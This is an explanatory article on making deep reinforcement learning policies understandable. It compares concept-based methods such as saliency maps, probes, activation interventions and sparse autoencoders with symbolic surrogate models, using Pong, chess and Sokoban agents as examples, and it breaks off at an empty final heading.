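# Making deep reinforcement learning policies understandable: attaching human concepts to a neural network, or approximating it with a symbolic model

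## Why is a trained reinforcement learning agent hard to understand, and what are the two routes?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring it the most reward. In deep reinforcement learning, the agent chooses its actions with a neural network. Such networks have mastered Atari games, beaten Go champions and made simulated robots run, but they consist of large arrays of numbers that don't show a reader why the agent picks one action over another. The field of explainable reinforcement learning tries to explain these choices. Some researchers attach human concepts to the network, while others approximate its choices with a second model that people can read.

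### Pong as a decision problem

The Atari game Pong is a convenient example because anyone can see what a sensible player should do. In the widely used software version documented in Farama's *Pong*, the agent controls the right paddle, the computer controls the left one, and each tries to get the ball past the other. The agent receives each frame as a grid of 210 by 160 pixels with three colour values each, or 100,800 numbers. It has six joystick commands, but these only move the paddle up, move it down or leave it where it is.

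Researchers describe such a task as a Markov decision process. $S$ stands for all the states the game can be in, and $A$ for all the actions the agent can take. The chance that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$ is written $p(s' \mid s, a)$ and called the transition function. The reward function $R$ gives the reward for each step, and the discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. In Pong, the state is, in effect, the positions and velocities of the ball and the two paddles. The transition function is the game's code, which the agent cannot access. The reward is +1 when the ball passes the opponent, −1 when it passes the agent, and 0 otherwise. A game runs until one side has 21 points, so a perfect score is 21.

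"Markov" means that the present state and action alone determine the probabilities of what comes next. A single frame fails that condition because it does not show which way the ball is moving, so agents usually receive several frames at once. In *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024) gave the ordinary deep agents in their experiments the last four frames.

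A policy, written $\pi$, is the rule by which the agent chooses an action in each state. Some policies name one action outright; others give each action a probability, and the agent draws from them. The return is the total reward from some moment on, usually with later rewards discounted:

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

With $\gamma = 0.99$, a point that the agent will win twenty decisions from now counts for $0.99^{20}$, or about 0.82. The value function $V^\pi(s)$ is the expected return from state $s$ if the agent follows $\pi$. The Q-function $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the expected return if the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$ and follows $\pi$ afterwards. When the ball is about to arrive a little above the agent's paddle, Q might be 0.7 for "up" and −0.9 for "down". When the ball has just left the paddle, the Q-values of all the actions are close together, because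 the agent has time to make up for a wasted move. Some training methods learn the Q-function and pick the action with the highest value. Others adjust the policy directly, making actions more likely when good returns followed them.

### Why the network is opaque

Even a small network that plays Pong from pixels can have about 1.28 million weights. Its input is an 80 by 80 image of what changed between two frames, it has one layer of 200 hidden units, and its output is the probability of moving up. Each hidden unit adds up 6,400 weighted pixel changes and passes on the sum if it is positive and zero if it is not. The output unit then weighs the 200 results. This arithmetic is easy to check, but none of the weights stands for the ball or for the gap between ball and paddle. Some hidden units do respond to a ball travelling along a particular line, but training doesn't encourage the network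 to use one unit per idea, because the reward depends only on its actions.

One obvious way to understand an agent is to use an importance map, or saliency map, which highlights the parts of the frame that most affect the network's choice but doesn't show how the network relates them. In Pong, Delfosse and colleagues found that such maps highlight the ball and both paddles. They also caught their agents taking a shortcut, lining their paddle up with the opponent's paddle instead of the ball. The map looks much the same for both strategies. In *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, Milani, Topin and colleagues (2022) criticize saliency papers more generally, because most claims in the ones they reviewed are explanations that researchers either devised after looking at the maps or already had in mind.

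Everything so far also applies to an image classifier, but sequential decisions add further difficulties. An agent's action changes the states it will meet, whereas a classifier's output doesn't affect which picture it gets next. An odd move may therefore make sense only as preparation for a position several moves later. For example, if the paddle starts to rise while the ball is still flying towards the opponent, nothing in the current frame justifies the move. The justification, if there is one, is where the ball will come back.

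The agent also isn't told which action was right. A classifier learns from labelled examples, while a Pong agent gets its +1 perhaps twenty frames after the shot that earned it. The paddle's movements during those frames didn't affect the point, but a simple training method credits them anyway. Over thousands of games, the agent comes to favour useful actions because they precede points more often, but useless ones may survive because nothing penalises them. If a trained agent jitters its paddle after a winning shot, the jitter may serve no purpose, and an explanation that gives it one would then be wrong.

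### What each route returns for one frame

Semantic augmentation keeps the neural policy and attaches human concepts to its inputs, internal activity or behaviour, or makes it use such concepts to decide. A concept is any property or relation that a person can name, such as "the ball is above the paddle". A symbolic surrogate, also called a glass-box model, is a readable model (a tree, program, formula, set of rules or automaton) that researchers fit to approximate the neural policy. Fitting the surrogate is a form of distillation, which means training one model to reproduce the outputs of another, called the teacher. Here the teacher is the neural policy.

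At one moment in a game of Pong (the numbers are invented), the ball is coming towards the agent, 12 pixels above the centre of its paddle. The opponent's paddle is level with the ball. The network outputs "up".

The output of semantic augmentation here depends on where the concepts are added. At the input, it is an object-centric state, which lists the positions and speeds of the ball and the two paddles in place of pixels. Inside the network, a probe (a small classifier trained to read a concept from the hidden units' activity) might return "ball above own paddle: yes, 97%". Applied to behaviour, semantic augmentation might label this stretch of play "moving to intercept". A concept bottleneck makes all information pass through a layer of named concepts before the agent chooses an action. It returns the values of those concepts, such as "vertical distance from paddle to ball: 12". In all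 these cases, a neural network may still turn the concepts into an action, and that step remains unexplained.

A surrogate returns a rule. For the same frame, a decision tree might choose "up" because the ball is approaching and is more than 4 pixels above the paddle's centre. This rule shows how the tree, rather than the agent, gets from concepts to an action. *Explaining Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents In The Atari Domain* (2021) describes its surrogate, which predicts the agent's action from readable features, as "a proxy for directly explaining the agent".

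A tree that tests single pixels would mean nothing to a reader, so surrogates need a human vocabulary just as semantic augmentation does. The choice of vocabulary limits what they can reveal. In *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018) fitted a 769-node tree to a Pong network that read images and averaged a perfect 21 over 50 games. The tree also scores 21. Its features are the position and velocity of the ball and the position and motion of the agent's own paddle. They don't include the opponent's paddle, so if the network used it, the tree could not show that.

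Some policies are symbolic from the start, so neither route covers them. Baugh, Dickens and Russo, in *Neural DNF-MT*, train a model that combines neural and symbolic parts end to end, using ordinary deep reinforcement learning algorithms and no teacher. Milani and colleagues describe a decision tree that can be trained like a network because its tests are smooth rather than yes-or-no. Its designers convert them to yes-or-no tests after training, which reduces performance somewhat. In such work the readable model is the agent itself, so it doesn't have to match another model. Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Research Community in Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, report that direct training produces simpler policies than imitation does, but that it suffers from instability, limited theory or a need for built-in assumptions.

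Bewley, in *Am I Building a White Box Agent*, warns researchers not to conflate building a readable agent with interpreting an unreadable one. Optimising a model to match the network is likely to reduce its performance on the task, and optimising it for the task is likely to make it match the network less closely. If engineers switch off the network and let a surrogate tree play instead, the tree becomes the agent. Its rules then explain the play exactly, though they may still not explain the network.

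### Judging an explanation

Faithfulness is how far an explanation gives the real causes of the agent's choices. Fidelity is narrower and easier to count: it is how often a surrogate $\hat\pi$ chooses the teacher's action over a stated set of states. If $d$ is the distribution of those states, then

$$\text{fidelity}_d(\hat\pi) = \Pr_{s \sim d}\,[\hat\pi(s) = \pi(s)].$$

The subscript matters because states from the teacher's own games may leave out the positions that a surrogate's mistakes would lead to. Milani and colleagues caution that an imitating policy may not perform well in situations its examples never covered. Researchers also use competing measures of fidelity, and they often use the two words interchangeably.

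A symbolic model can have high fidelity, meaning that it usually picks the same actions as the network, without being faithful to how the network chooses them. As long as the opponent's paddle stays level with the ball, a rule about the ball and a rule about that paddle pick the same actions, so counting how often each rule agrees with the network can't show which one describes it. Changing the game so that the paddle no longer stays level with the ball might show which rule the network follows.

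Simulatability is how easily a person can work out a model's action by hand, or read the whole model. Kohler and colleagues describe it as the time a person needs to compute the output. It depends more on the particular model than on its type. *A Survey on Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (2021) gives the example that a very deep tree can lack simulatability, while a network with a few hidden units can have it. The Pong tree of Bastani and colleagues falls in between. They limited the depth of their trees to 16, so a reader can trace one frame to its action in at most 16 comparisons, but would have to take in 385 endpoints to know what the tree does in general.

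Following one frame through the tree gives a local explanation, which accounts for one choice in one state, while reading the whole tree gives a global explanation, which covers the whole policy. A post-hoc explanation comes from extra work on an agent after training, as with a probe, while a built-in or intrinsic explanation comes from the agent's own design, as with a concept bottleneck. Surrogates are hard to classify this way because the tree is readable in itself but is a post-hoc explanation of the network, and the reader comes to understand the approximation rather than the network itself.

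### No agreed taxonomy

Researchers have not agreed on how to sort these methods. Saulières (2026), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, reviews over 250 papers from the years up to 2024, finds no consensus among a dozen earlier surveys, and proposes a new scheme that sorts methods by what they explain (a policy, a sequence of play or a single action) and how. Milani and colleagues sort them by whether they explain the features behind single actions, the influence of training and environment, or long-term behaviour. They class one Pong tree as an explanation of single actions, while Saulières classes the same tree as an explanation of a whole policy. *A Survey on Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* divides the field by component, into inputs, models of the environment and decision-making. Kohler and colleagues consider the lack of shared definitions the field's biggest challenge.

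Saulières lists 34 works that fit a readable surrogate to a policy, half of them using decision trees, and 54 in which the policy itself is readable. The second figure is generous because, according to the survey, about a dozen of those works did not aim at readability. There is no matching count for semantic augmentation, whose methods are spread across several of the survey's headings and range from rewriting states as objects to visually mapping a network's hidden activity.

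Dividing these methods into semantic augmentation and symbolic surrogates is one of several ways to classify them, and it is useful because it separates two kinds of error. Semantic augmentation may identify a concept that the network represents but does not use, while a symbolic surrogate may clearly describe a policy that the network does not follow.

Some methods combine both routes and have the risks of both. Delfosse and colleagues built SCoBots (successive concept bottleneck agents), which take a list of objects and compute relations between them, such as distances. A small network learns to act on those relations, and the researchers then distil that network into a decision tree. *Interpretable end-to-end Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning agents* (2024) follows the same design, but a neural network learns to find the objects without labels, and a set of rules replaces the decision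 tree.

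## Can human concepts be found inside a trained network, and does the agent use them?

Researchers can look for human concepts in a trained agent without altering it, either by finding which parts of the screen affect its choices or by searching the activity of its hidden units. A match is often easy to find, but a network can carry information that doesn't affect its actions. The more convincing studies therefore change something in the game or the network and check whether the agent's behaviour changes as the explanation predicts.

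### Saliency maps and what they leave out

*Exploratory Not Explanatory* (Atrey, Clary and Jensen, 2019) compares three ways of computing a saliency map. Jacobian saliency measures how much an action's score $z_a$ would change if a pixel $x_i$ changed slightly, which is the size of the derivative $\partial z_a / \partial x_i$. Perturbation saliency blurs a small patch of the frame, runs the network again and records how much the output changes, then repeats this for the other patches. Object saliency finds objects by comparing the frame with stored pictures of them, paints over one object at a time in the background colour, and records the change in the Q-values.

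Object saliency comes closest to human concepts because it scores named objects. In a Pong frame, it might give 0.6 for the ball and 0.2 for the opponent's paddle. But it doesn't show which property of the ball matters, such as its height or speed. The edited frames also contain things the game never draws, such as blurred patches, so the network's response to them may have little to do with how it normally plays.

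Atrey and colleagues found 46 claims about agents in 11 papers that used saliency maps as evidence, but only three of the claims came with any further experiment. They then tested three explanations based on such maps in Toybox, a version of several Atari games. Toybox lets researchers change the state of the game rather than the picture, and the game's own code then draws the new frame.

The first explanation was that agents learn to aim at tunnels in Breakout, in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock bricks out of a wall. People had concluded this because agents often break a tunnel through the wall, and saliency is high around it. If they were right, shifting the wall sideways should move the area of high saliency along with the tunnel. Instead, the saliency weakened when the wall moved left and strengthened when it moved right. Moving the ball and the paddle left as well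 did not restore the original pattern. This is good evidence against a general concept of a tunnel, though the agent may still have a much narrower concept of a tunnel in the place where it usually makes one.

The other two came from Amidar, a game similar to Pac-Man. The score on the screen was often as salient as the player's figure, although it has no effect on the game. The researchers froze the displayed score, made it count down, reset it at intervals or replaced it with random numbers. The agent's reward fell by different amounts, mostly because the agent died early, while the saliency of the score stayed much the same. The saliency map correctly showed that the score mattered to the agent, but not how. The last test examined whether enemies were more salient when they were near the player, as they had seemed to be. Saliency barely changed when the researchers moved the enemies closer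 or further away, with correlations between −0.06 and 0.04.

Atrey and colleagues conclude that saliency maps are useful for generating hypotheses but do not explain behaviour by themselves.

### Reading a concept with a probe

With a probe, researchers can check whether a particular concept is readable from the hidden activity. The procedure has four steps.

1. Collect many states and label each one with the value of the concept. In a game, a short program can usually do this.
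2. Run the network on each state and record the activity of one layer as a list of numbers, $h$.
3. Fit a simple classifier that predicts the label from $h$. A linear probe computes $\sigma(w \cdot h + b)$, where $w$ holds one weight per hidden unit, $b$ is a constant and $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$ turns the result into a probability.
4. Test the classifier on new states and compare it with a baseline.

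Take a Pong network with only two hidden units and the concept "the ball is above the agent's paddle". Suppose that fitting gives $w = (2, -1)$ and $b = -1$. For state A in the table below, the probe's score is $2 \times 2.0 - 1 \times 0.5 - 1 = 2.5$, which corresponds to a probability of 0.92 that the ball is above the paddle. (All the numbers are invented.)

| State | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Ball above? | Probe's score | Probability |
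|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | 0.5 | yes | 2.5 | 0.92 |
| B | 1.5 | 1.0 | yes | 1.0 | 0.73 |
| C | 0.5 | 1.0 | no | −1.0 | 0.27 |
| D | 0.0 | 0.5 | no | −1.5 | 0.18 |

The probe classifies all four states correctly, but it learned from those states. Suppose it is then tested on 100 new states, half of them with the ball above the paddle, and gets 92 right. Guessing would get about 50 right, but a better baseline is a second probe that receives the raw frame instead of the hidden activity. If the second probe gets only 60 right, the network has made the concept much easier to read, whereas a score of 90 would mean it has made almost no difference.

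The second baseline is needed because the network computes its activity from the frame, so the activity cannot contain information that the frame lacks. The layers can only put the information into a form that a simple classifier can use. The probe also has to stay simple, because a powerful one could compute the concept itself.

### Chess concepts in AlphaZero

The best-known early study to use probes on a game-playing agent examined AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself and never saw a human game. In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) tested whether it had still learned human concepts. They took positions from 100,000 games in a chess archive and labelled them automatically. Some labels were scores from the conventional chess engine Stockfish 8, such as those for king safety and piece mobility. The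 researchers defined another 116 concepts themselves, such as whether a player has both bishops.

Each layer of AlphaZero's network produces 16,384 numbers for a position. To keep the probes from fitting noise, the researchers penalised large weights. For a concept with a numerical value $c_n$ in position $n$, they chose the weights that minimise

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} (w \cdot z_n + b - c_n)^2 + \lambda \left(\lVert w \rVert_1 + |b|\right),$$

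where $z_n$ is the layer's activity and $\lVert w \rVert_1$ is the sum of the absolute weights. This penalty pushes most weights to exactly zero, so each probe reads only a small part of the layer. The researchers repeated the fit for every concept, every layer and many saved versions of the network from different stages of training. They scored the probes on new positions with $r^2$, which is 1 for perfect prediction and 0 for always guessing the average. As controls, they fitted probes to the raw board and to random numbers in place of a concept.

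Many concepts could be read from the network. Once it had trained for 64,000 steps, the probes predicted Stockfish's overall evaluation of a position with an $r^2$ above 0.75 after ten layers. Many concepts began to appear at around 32,000 steps, when AlphaZero's choice of openings was also changing quickly. The opponent's checkmate threats became easier to read from layer to layer, which suggests that the network looks at least one move ahead. Other concepts, such as the balance of threats, were easiest to read in an early layer and became harder to read later, perhaps because the network used them for an intermediate result. The probes failed on some concepts, many of them about pawns.

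In the positions where the probe for Stockfish's evaluation most overestimated White's advantage, White could always capture Black's queen. Stockfish's evaluation can leave out an unfinished exchange because Stockfish's search plays it out, but AlphaZero's network has to account for it.

These results show that human concepts can be read from a network that never learned from people. But as McGrath and colleagues acknowledge, the results are still correlations. A probe may detect something that merely accompanies the concept, and it cannot show whether the network uses the information the probe detects.

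### Editing the activity to test for use

A concept that can be read from a network's activations may have no effect on the agent's actions, because training doesn't necessarily remove harmless information. For example, the last hidden layer of a Pong network could encode the position of the opponent's paddle even if the output weights give it no influence on the agent's actions.

An agent's actions can also match a probe's output even if shifting the activity along the probe's weights does not change those actions. Suppose that the agent with the two-unit network moves up when $h_1 + 2h_2$ is greater than 2.75 and otherwise moves down. This sum is 3.0 in state A, 3.5 in B, 2.5 in C and 1.0 in D, so the agent moves up exactly when the ball is above the paddle, in agreement with the probe. In state C, where the ball is below the paddle, adding the probe's weights $(2, -1)$ to the activity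 changes it from $(0.5, 1.0)$ to $(2.5, 0.0)$ and raises the probe's probability for "above" from 0.27 to 0.98. But $h_1 + 2h_2$ is still 2.5, so the agent still moves down.

A second agent that moves up whenever $h_1$ is greater than 1 makes the same choices in all four states, and the same edit makes it move up in state C. If the output weights the units by $v$, adding $w$ changes the output by $v \cdot w$, which is 0 for the first agent and 2 for the second. A single edit therefore distinguishes two agents that probing on these states could not.

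Researchers call such an edit an activation intervention. They predict how the agent's behaviour should change, add the concept's direction to the network's activity while the agent plays, and compare the result with an edit of the same size in a random direction, since a large enough push in any direction may disrupt the network. If the edit fails, the agent may still use the concept through a different direction. The first agent above, for example, does respond to the height of the ball, but through a different combination of its units.

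Other interventions set some units to zero (ablation) or replace their activity with activity from another state (activation patching). *The Weight of Silence* (2026), a study of a chess model that reasons in its hidden activity, applies six interventions because the effect of any one might be a side effect of the way it damages the network.

Ablation results are especially easy to overinterpret. *Emergent Sparsity in Frozen Random CNN Feature Extractors for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Norton, 2026) describes Atari agents whose vision layers kept their random starting weights while the later layers learned. In a version of Pong without randomness, the first of those later layers used as few as one to three of its 64 neurons, and removing the active neurons reduced the agent to random play. The agent needs these neurons, but if one neuron carries all the agent's information about the game,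 removing it will ruin the agent's play whatever the neuron represents. To connect the neuron with a concept, an experimenter would have to change its activity and predict a particular move.

### Plans in a Sokoban agent

The most thorough work of this kind on a reinforcement learning agent uses Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets in a walled grid. The player can't pull boxes, so one wrong push can make the puzzle unsolvable. Agents with a design called DRC play it well and solve more levels when given extra time before their first move. This looks like planning, although nobody gave the agents a model of the game.

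Bush, Chung and colleagues' *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) examined a DRC agent that plays on an 8 by 8 board. Each of the agent's three layers keeps 32 numbers for every square and updates them three times per move. The researchers guessed that a plan would consist of two concepts for each square: the direction from which the agent will next step onto it, and the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it. Each concept can be up, down, left, right or never. Since both concepts concern the future, the researchers labeled them by watching how each game continued.

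The probes were tiny, with only 160 weights for the five values, because they predicted what would happen on a square from just the 32 numbers for that square. They did far better than baseline probes, which received the same square of the visible board. Adding the eight surrounding squares greatly helped the baseline but helped these probes only a little. This suggests that the network stores its predictions about a square in the numbers for that square.

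The probes' arrows, read across the whole board, formed connected routes from boxes to targets. Some routes grew forward from a box and others backward from a target, and in some levels the agent dropped a blocked route. When the researchers made the agent wait for five moves, the probes predicted its later behaviour more accurately.

Bush and colleagues then tried to change the plan. They built levels with a short route, which the agent would normally take, and a long one. They added the probe's direction for "never" to the squares of the short route, and the direction for the desired movement to the start of the long route. An edit counted as successful if the agent solved the level by the long route. The table gives the percentage of successful edits, averaged over five probes.

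| Edit | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's route, trained probe | 94.6 | 90.1 | 98.8 |
| Agent's route, random direction | 33.7 | 29.8 | 27.8 |
| Box's route, trained probe | 56.2 | 72.7 | 80.6 |
| Box's route, random direction | 31.5 | 30.9 | 4.1 |

The agent's own route was easy to redirect. The evidence for the box's route is weaker in the first layer, where random directions succeeded almost a third of the time. Results for random directions also varied widely, with standard deviations of up to 38 percentage points, so some happened to work well. In the third layer, however, the difference from random directions is hard to explain unless the network acts on the plan.

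Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, worked out much of the mechanism in a similar network that receives the board as a picture. The network has 96 channels, each of which is one of the 32 numbers in a layer, taken over the whole board. The researchers found parts of the plan in 59 of them. For example, one channel is active on the squares from which the agent will push a box down. When they erased what the 59 channels had carried over from the previous step, the share of levels solved fell by 57.6%. Erasing the other 37 reduced it by 10.5%, and erasing 37 randomly chosen plan channels reduced it by 41.3%, so the difference does not come only from the number of channels.

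The network builds its plan with kernels, small patterns of weights that it applies at every square. Some kernels mark the first step of a route next to a box or a target. Others extend the route one square at a time, forward from boxes and backward from targets, turning it when the way ahead is blocked. Walls produce negative activity, which spreads back along a route and erases it. If two directions are active on the same square, each suppresses the other until only the stronger one remains.

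The researchers used this account to change the network's weights. After they strengthened the extending kernels by a factor of 1.4, the agent solved a 40 by 40 level, although it had trained only on 10 by 10 boards. They also found the same kinds of kernels in four other trained networks.

Taufeeque and colleagues compared their channels with earlier probes on the same task. They tried to change the agent's action by editing either the channels or the network's activity along the probes' directions, and counted how often each method worked. For box movements, editing the channels worked 86.3% of the time and editing along the probes' directions worked 82.5% of the time. For agent movements, the figures were 53.2% and 20.7%. The researchers conclude that the probes had also put weight on channels that only correlate with the plan. As in the two-unit example, a probe can predict well even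 though its direction is partly wrong. The account is still incomplete because 21 of the 96 channels have no label.

### When a concept matters but does not decide the move

Even a concept that passes both tests may not explain what the agent does. Leela Chess Zero is an open-source chess engine that learns the same way as AlphaZero. In 2024, Jenner and colleagues found that its network represents future moves in puzzles it solves, and that disturbing this information makes the network less likely to choose the right move.

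In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) examined puzzles that the network gets wrong. They used a technique called the logit lens, which applies the network's final, move-choosing stage to the activity after each layer to show what it would play if the later layers added nothing. In 8,648 puzzles, the correct move was the network's first choice after an earlier layer but not at the end. In some of these, it passed over an immediate checkmate.

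The look-ahead still worked in these positions. When Sandmann and colleagues repeated the earlier tests, the future moves were still readable, and disturbing them still lowered the probability of the correct move. The error arose in the network's late layers, which gave more weight to safety. Most of the correct moves were checks or captures, and 87.3% of the puzzles involved a sacrifice, but the network chose a quiet move in 68.3% of cases. When the researchers steered the activity against this preference for safety, the network solved 71.7% of the puzzles.

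In such a position, the network represents the winning sequence, and this affects its output. But citing that representation to explain the quiet move the network actually plays would be misleading, because an intervention measures how much a concept contributes, and other contributions may outweigh it.

### Concepts found without labels

A probe can only find a concept that someone has thought of and labelled. An agent that plays better than people may rely on concepts that nobody has named, and several methods look for these directly in the network's activity.

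Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, searched AlphaZero for chess ideas that could be new to grandmasters. When AlphaZero chooses a move, it searches through possible continuations and prefers one of them. The researchers assumed that some concept explains this preference. They looked for a direction $v$ along which the activity $z_t^+$ in the preferred line is at least as high as the activity $z_t^-$ in a worse line, at every step $t$:

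$$\min \lVert v \rVert_1 \quad \text{such that} \quad v \cdot z_t^+ \ge v \cdot z_t^- \ \text{ for all } t.$$

For concepts that involve avoiding something, the inequality is reversed. This procedure produces many directions, some of them trivial, so the researchers filtered them. They first took an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the right move in positions illustrating the concept, trained it on some of these positions and tested it on the rest. This step removed 97.6% of the concepts. They then removed 27.1% of the remainder because activity from human games could account for them just as well as activity from AlphaZero's own games.

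In the final test, four leading grandmasters tried puzzles built around three or four of the concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then tried new puzzles on the same concepts. The share of puzzles in which they found AlphaZero's move rose from 0% to 42%, from 33% to 58%, from 25% to 42% and from 38% to 44%. Each player had only 12 to 16 puzzles per stage, so the last gain is a single puzzle. In total, the players solved about 13 of 52 puzzles before the training and 24 of 52 after. This is encouraging, but there was no comparison group that studied other positions, so the players may partly have learned what AlphaZero's moves tend to look like. One player solved a puzzle on one concept before the training but failed a new puzzle on the same concept afterwards.

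Schut and colleagues also tested whether AlphaZero uses directions of this kind. When they strengthened these directions in AlphaZero's activity, it solved more puzzles on the matching theme. But they ran this test on known strategic themes with human labels, not on the new concepts. They had no names for the new concepts and described them through examples and links to familiar ideas, such as gaining space.

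More recent work often uses a sparse autoencoder, a method that researchers developed largely on language models. It is a small network that learns to rebuild the activity $x$ of a layer from a long list of features, only a few of which are active at once. If $\alpha_i$ is the activity of feature $i$ and $u_i$ is its direction, the reconstruction is $\hat{x} = b + \sum_i \alpha_i u_i$, and training minimises

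$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i \alpha_i.$$

The first term rewards an accurate reconstruction, and the second keeps most features at zero. There are usually more features than units in the layer, so ideas that share units can each have their own feature. Instead of using the second term, some versions fix the number of active features. *Do VLAs Know They Will Fail?* (2026), which looks for signs of success and failure in a robot policy, keeps the 64 strongest of 2,048 features.

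The autoencoder returns numbered features without names. Usually, a person names each feature by looking for what the inputs that activate it most strongly have in common. This is much like explaining a saliency map after seeing it, and the name may not fit other inputs. The problem may be severe in robot policies. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (Ahmed, Nag and colleagues, 2026) reports that an earlier study found at most one feature in ten to be general, while most responded only to a few scenes or attempts.

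Ahmed and colleagues used a rule instead of personal judgement to name features. They listed concepts in advance, such as "the gripper is about to close", and measured how well each one fits a feature. Precision is the share of the feature's activations in which the concept is true, and recall is the share of the concept's occurrences in which the feature is active. If a feature is active in 50 frames and the gripper is about to close in 48 of them, its precision is 0.96. If the gripper is about to close in 200 frames in total, its recall is 0.24. A feature receives a name only if both values are high enough and the name also holds in new attempts at the task. Many features passed, but none of the policy's individual neurons did.

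The researchers then tested whether the policy uses these features by holding one at a high value while the robot moved. For twelve of fourteen movement concepts in the policy OpenVLA, this raised the share of steps in the named direction from 0–25% to 92–100%. Random features held at the same strength did not steer the arm. This is about as clear as such evidence gets, although policies of this type learn mainly from demonstrations rather than from reward. The rule also works only for concepts on the list.

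*Interpretable GOHR Agents via Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses precision and recall in a similar check on an agent that plays the Game of Hidden Rules, where the player must discover which objects belong in which buckets. The autoencoder also learns to predict the agent's action from its features. This helps keep information that matters for behaviour, but it also makes a match with concepts such as "selected bucket" less surprising.

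Other methods build the discovered concepts into the agent, which ensures that it uses them. For agents that play Go on a 7 by 7 board, *Prism* (2026) clusters positions by the network's hidden activity, then trains a policy that receives only the cluster number. *Escaping Local Views* (Sun, Sun and colleagues, 2026) trains teams of agents that each condense what they have seen into a few concept slots. To keep the slots from becoming arbitrary codes, it also requires that a decoder can rebuild an agent's observation from them. With both methods, a person still has to work out what each cluster or slot means.

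An agent's choice can also be explained by comparison with similar example states, called prototypes, without naming any concepts. In a prototype-wrapper network, the action depends on how closely the current state resembles each prototype. Experts used to pick prototypes by hand, which was slow and hard to repeat consistently. Vamshi and Yang (2026), in *Principal Prototype Analysis on Manifold for Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, select them automatically. They record the agent's hidden activity as it plays, train a small network to place states with the same action close together, and choose the real state nearest to the learned centre of each group. In early experiments on standard control tasks, their agents performed as well as those with hand-picked prototypes.

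The user then sees a real situation instead of a label, but has to guess what it has in common with the current one. If a Pong frame resembles the example for "up", the user may assume the similarity is the height of the ball, even though the network is responding to the opponent's paddle.

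## Can an agent's behaviour be described in a vocabulary its users supply?

Other methods describe only what the agent does, in words its users already understand, without examining the network's internals. Most need only a record of states and actions, or a simulator in which to try actions, so they work equally well whether the policy is a neural network, a table or hand-written code. As with surrogates, the explanations are limited to what the vocabulary can express.

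### Answering "when" and "why not"

*Improving Robot Controller Transparency Through Autonomous Policy Explanation* (Hayes and Shah, 2017) describes a system that answers co-workers' questions about a robot's behaviour. Its vocabulary consists of Boolean predicates, which are true-or-false tests on the state. To answer "When do you move up?", the system looks for a short logical formula that is true of the states in which the agent moves up and false of the others.

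Take a Pong agent and three predicates: $A$ is "the ball is above my paddle", $B$ is "the ball is approaching" and $C$ is "the ball is in the upper half of the screen". Suppose that the recorded games contain these combinations:

| $A$: above | $B$: approaching | $C$: upper half | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | yes | up |
| yes | yes | no | up |
| yes | no | yes | stay |
| yes | no | no | stay |
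| no | yes | yes | down |
| no | yes | no | down |
| no | no | yes | stay |

The agent moves up in two of them, which gives the formula

$$(A \wedge B \wedge C) \vee (A \wedge B \wedge \neg C) = A \wedge B.$$

The two terms differ only in $C$, so $C$ makes no difference and they merge. The Quine–McCluskey procedure, a standard way to simplify logical formulas, repeats such mergers until no more are possible and then keeps as few terms as it can. A template turns the result into a sentence such as "I move up when the ball is above my paddle and approaching." To answer "Why aren't you moving up?", the system compares the current state with the "up" states. If the ball is above the paddle but flying away, the answer is that the ball is not approaching.

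The table has no row for a ball that is below the paddle, flying away and in the lower half, because the agent was never observed in that situation. The formula can cover this situation or exclude it, and the procedure uses whichever option makes the formula shorter, so an answer may cover situations in which the agent would behave differently.

Large vocabularies can also slow the method down. With $n$ predicates, the worst-case running time grows like $3^n/\ln n$, so going from ten predicates to twenty multiplies it by about 45,000. *Toward Policy Explanations for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2022) keeps only the predicates relevant to the question. For example, it drops those about fires and obstacles when the question is about rescuing a victim. This also shortens the answer, but somebody has to decide in advance which predicates are relevant.

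### Teams of agents that act separately

*Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Boggess, Kraus and Feng, 2026) extends the approach to teams in which each agent has its own policy, sees only its surroundings and acts without a shared clock, so it may be impossible to tell which of two tasks came first. The method records each run as a diagram that links two tasks only if their order is known. When a user asks when agents 2 and 4 do task C, the answer can list tasks that came before C as conditions that "must" hold, but it can list tasks with no known order relative to C only as conditions that "may" hold. The system also answers "why not" questions and questions about what the agents do next.

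Boggess and colleagues compared their own method with a baseline that applied Hayes and Shah's method to each agent separately and merged the answers. In a search-and-rescue task with nine agents, the baseline's answer to a "when" question listed 54 features, while their own method's answer listed nine certain and two uncertain ones. But in a warehouse with four agents and 19 tasks, their method's answer contained 153 uncertain features and no certain ones, which few people would find useful.

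The researchers then asked 21 people to predict the behaviour of a four-agent rescue team. Each person used both kinds of explanation and answered six questions with each, two of each type. They answered significantly more questions correctly with the new explanations for all three question types, and rated them higher on all seven measures, including understanding and trust. In another study, of the diagrams, 20 people answered 4.25 of six questions correctly on average, compared with 3.1 when they saw a separate graph for each agent. These are large gains, but the merged explanations could not express uncertainty, and neither study tested people without an explanation.

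The word "must" is also too strong. If the agents always happen to finish task A before task C, A can appear as a requirement for C even if they could do C without it. The formula describes the team's habits, which is enough to predict the team's next task but may mislead an operator who wants to change the order.

### Answering "why not my plan?"

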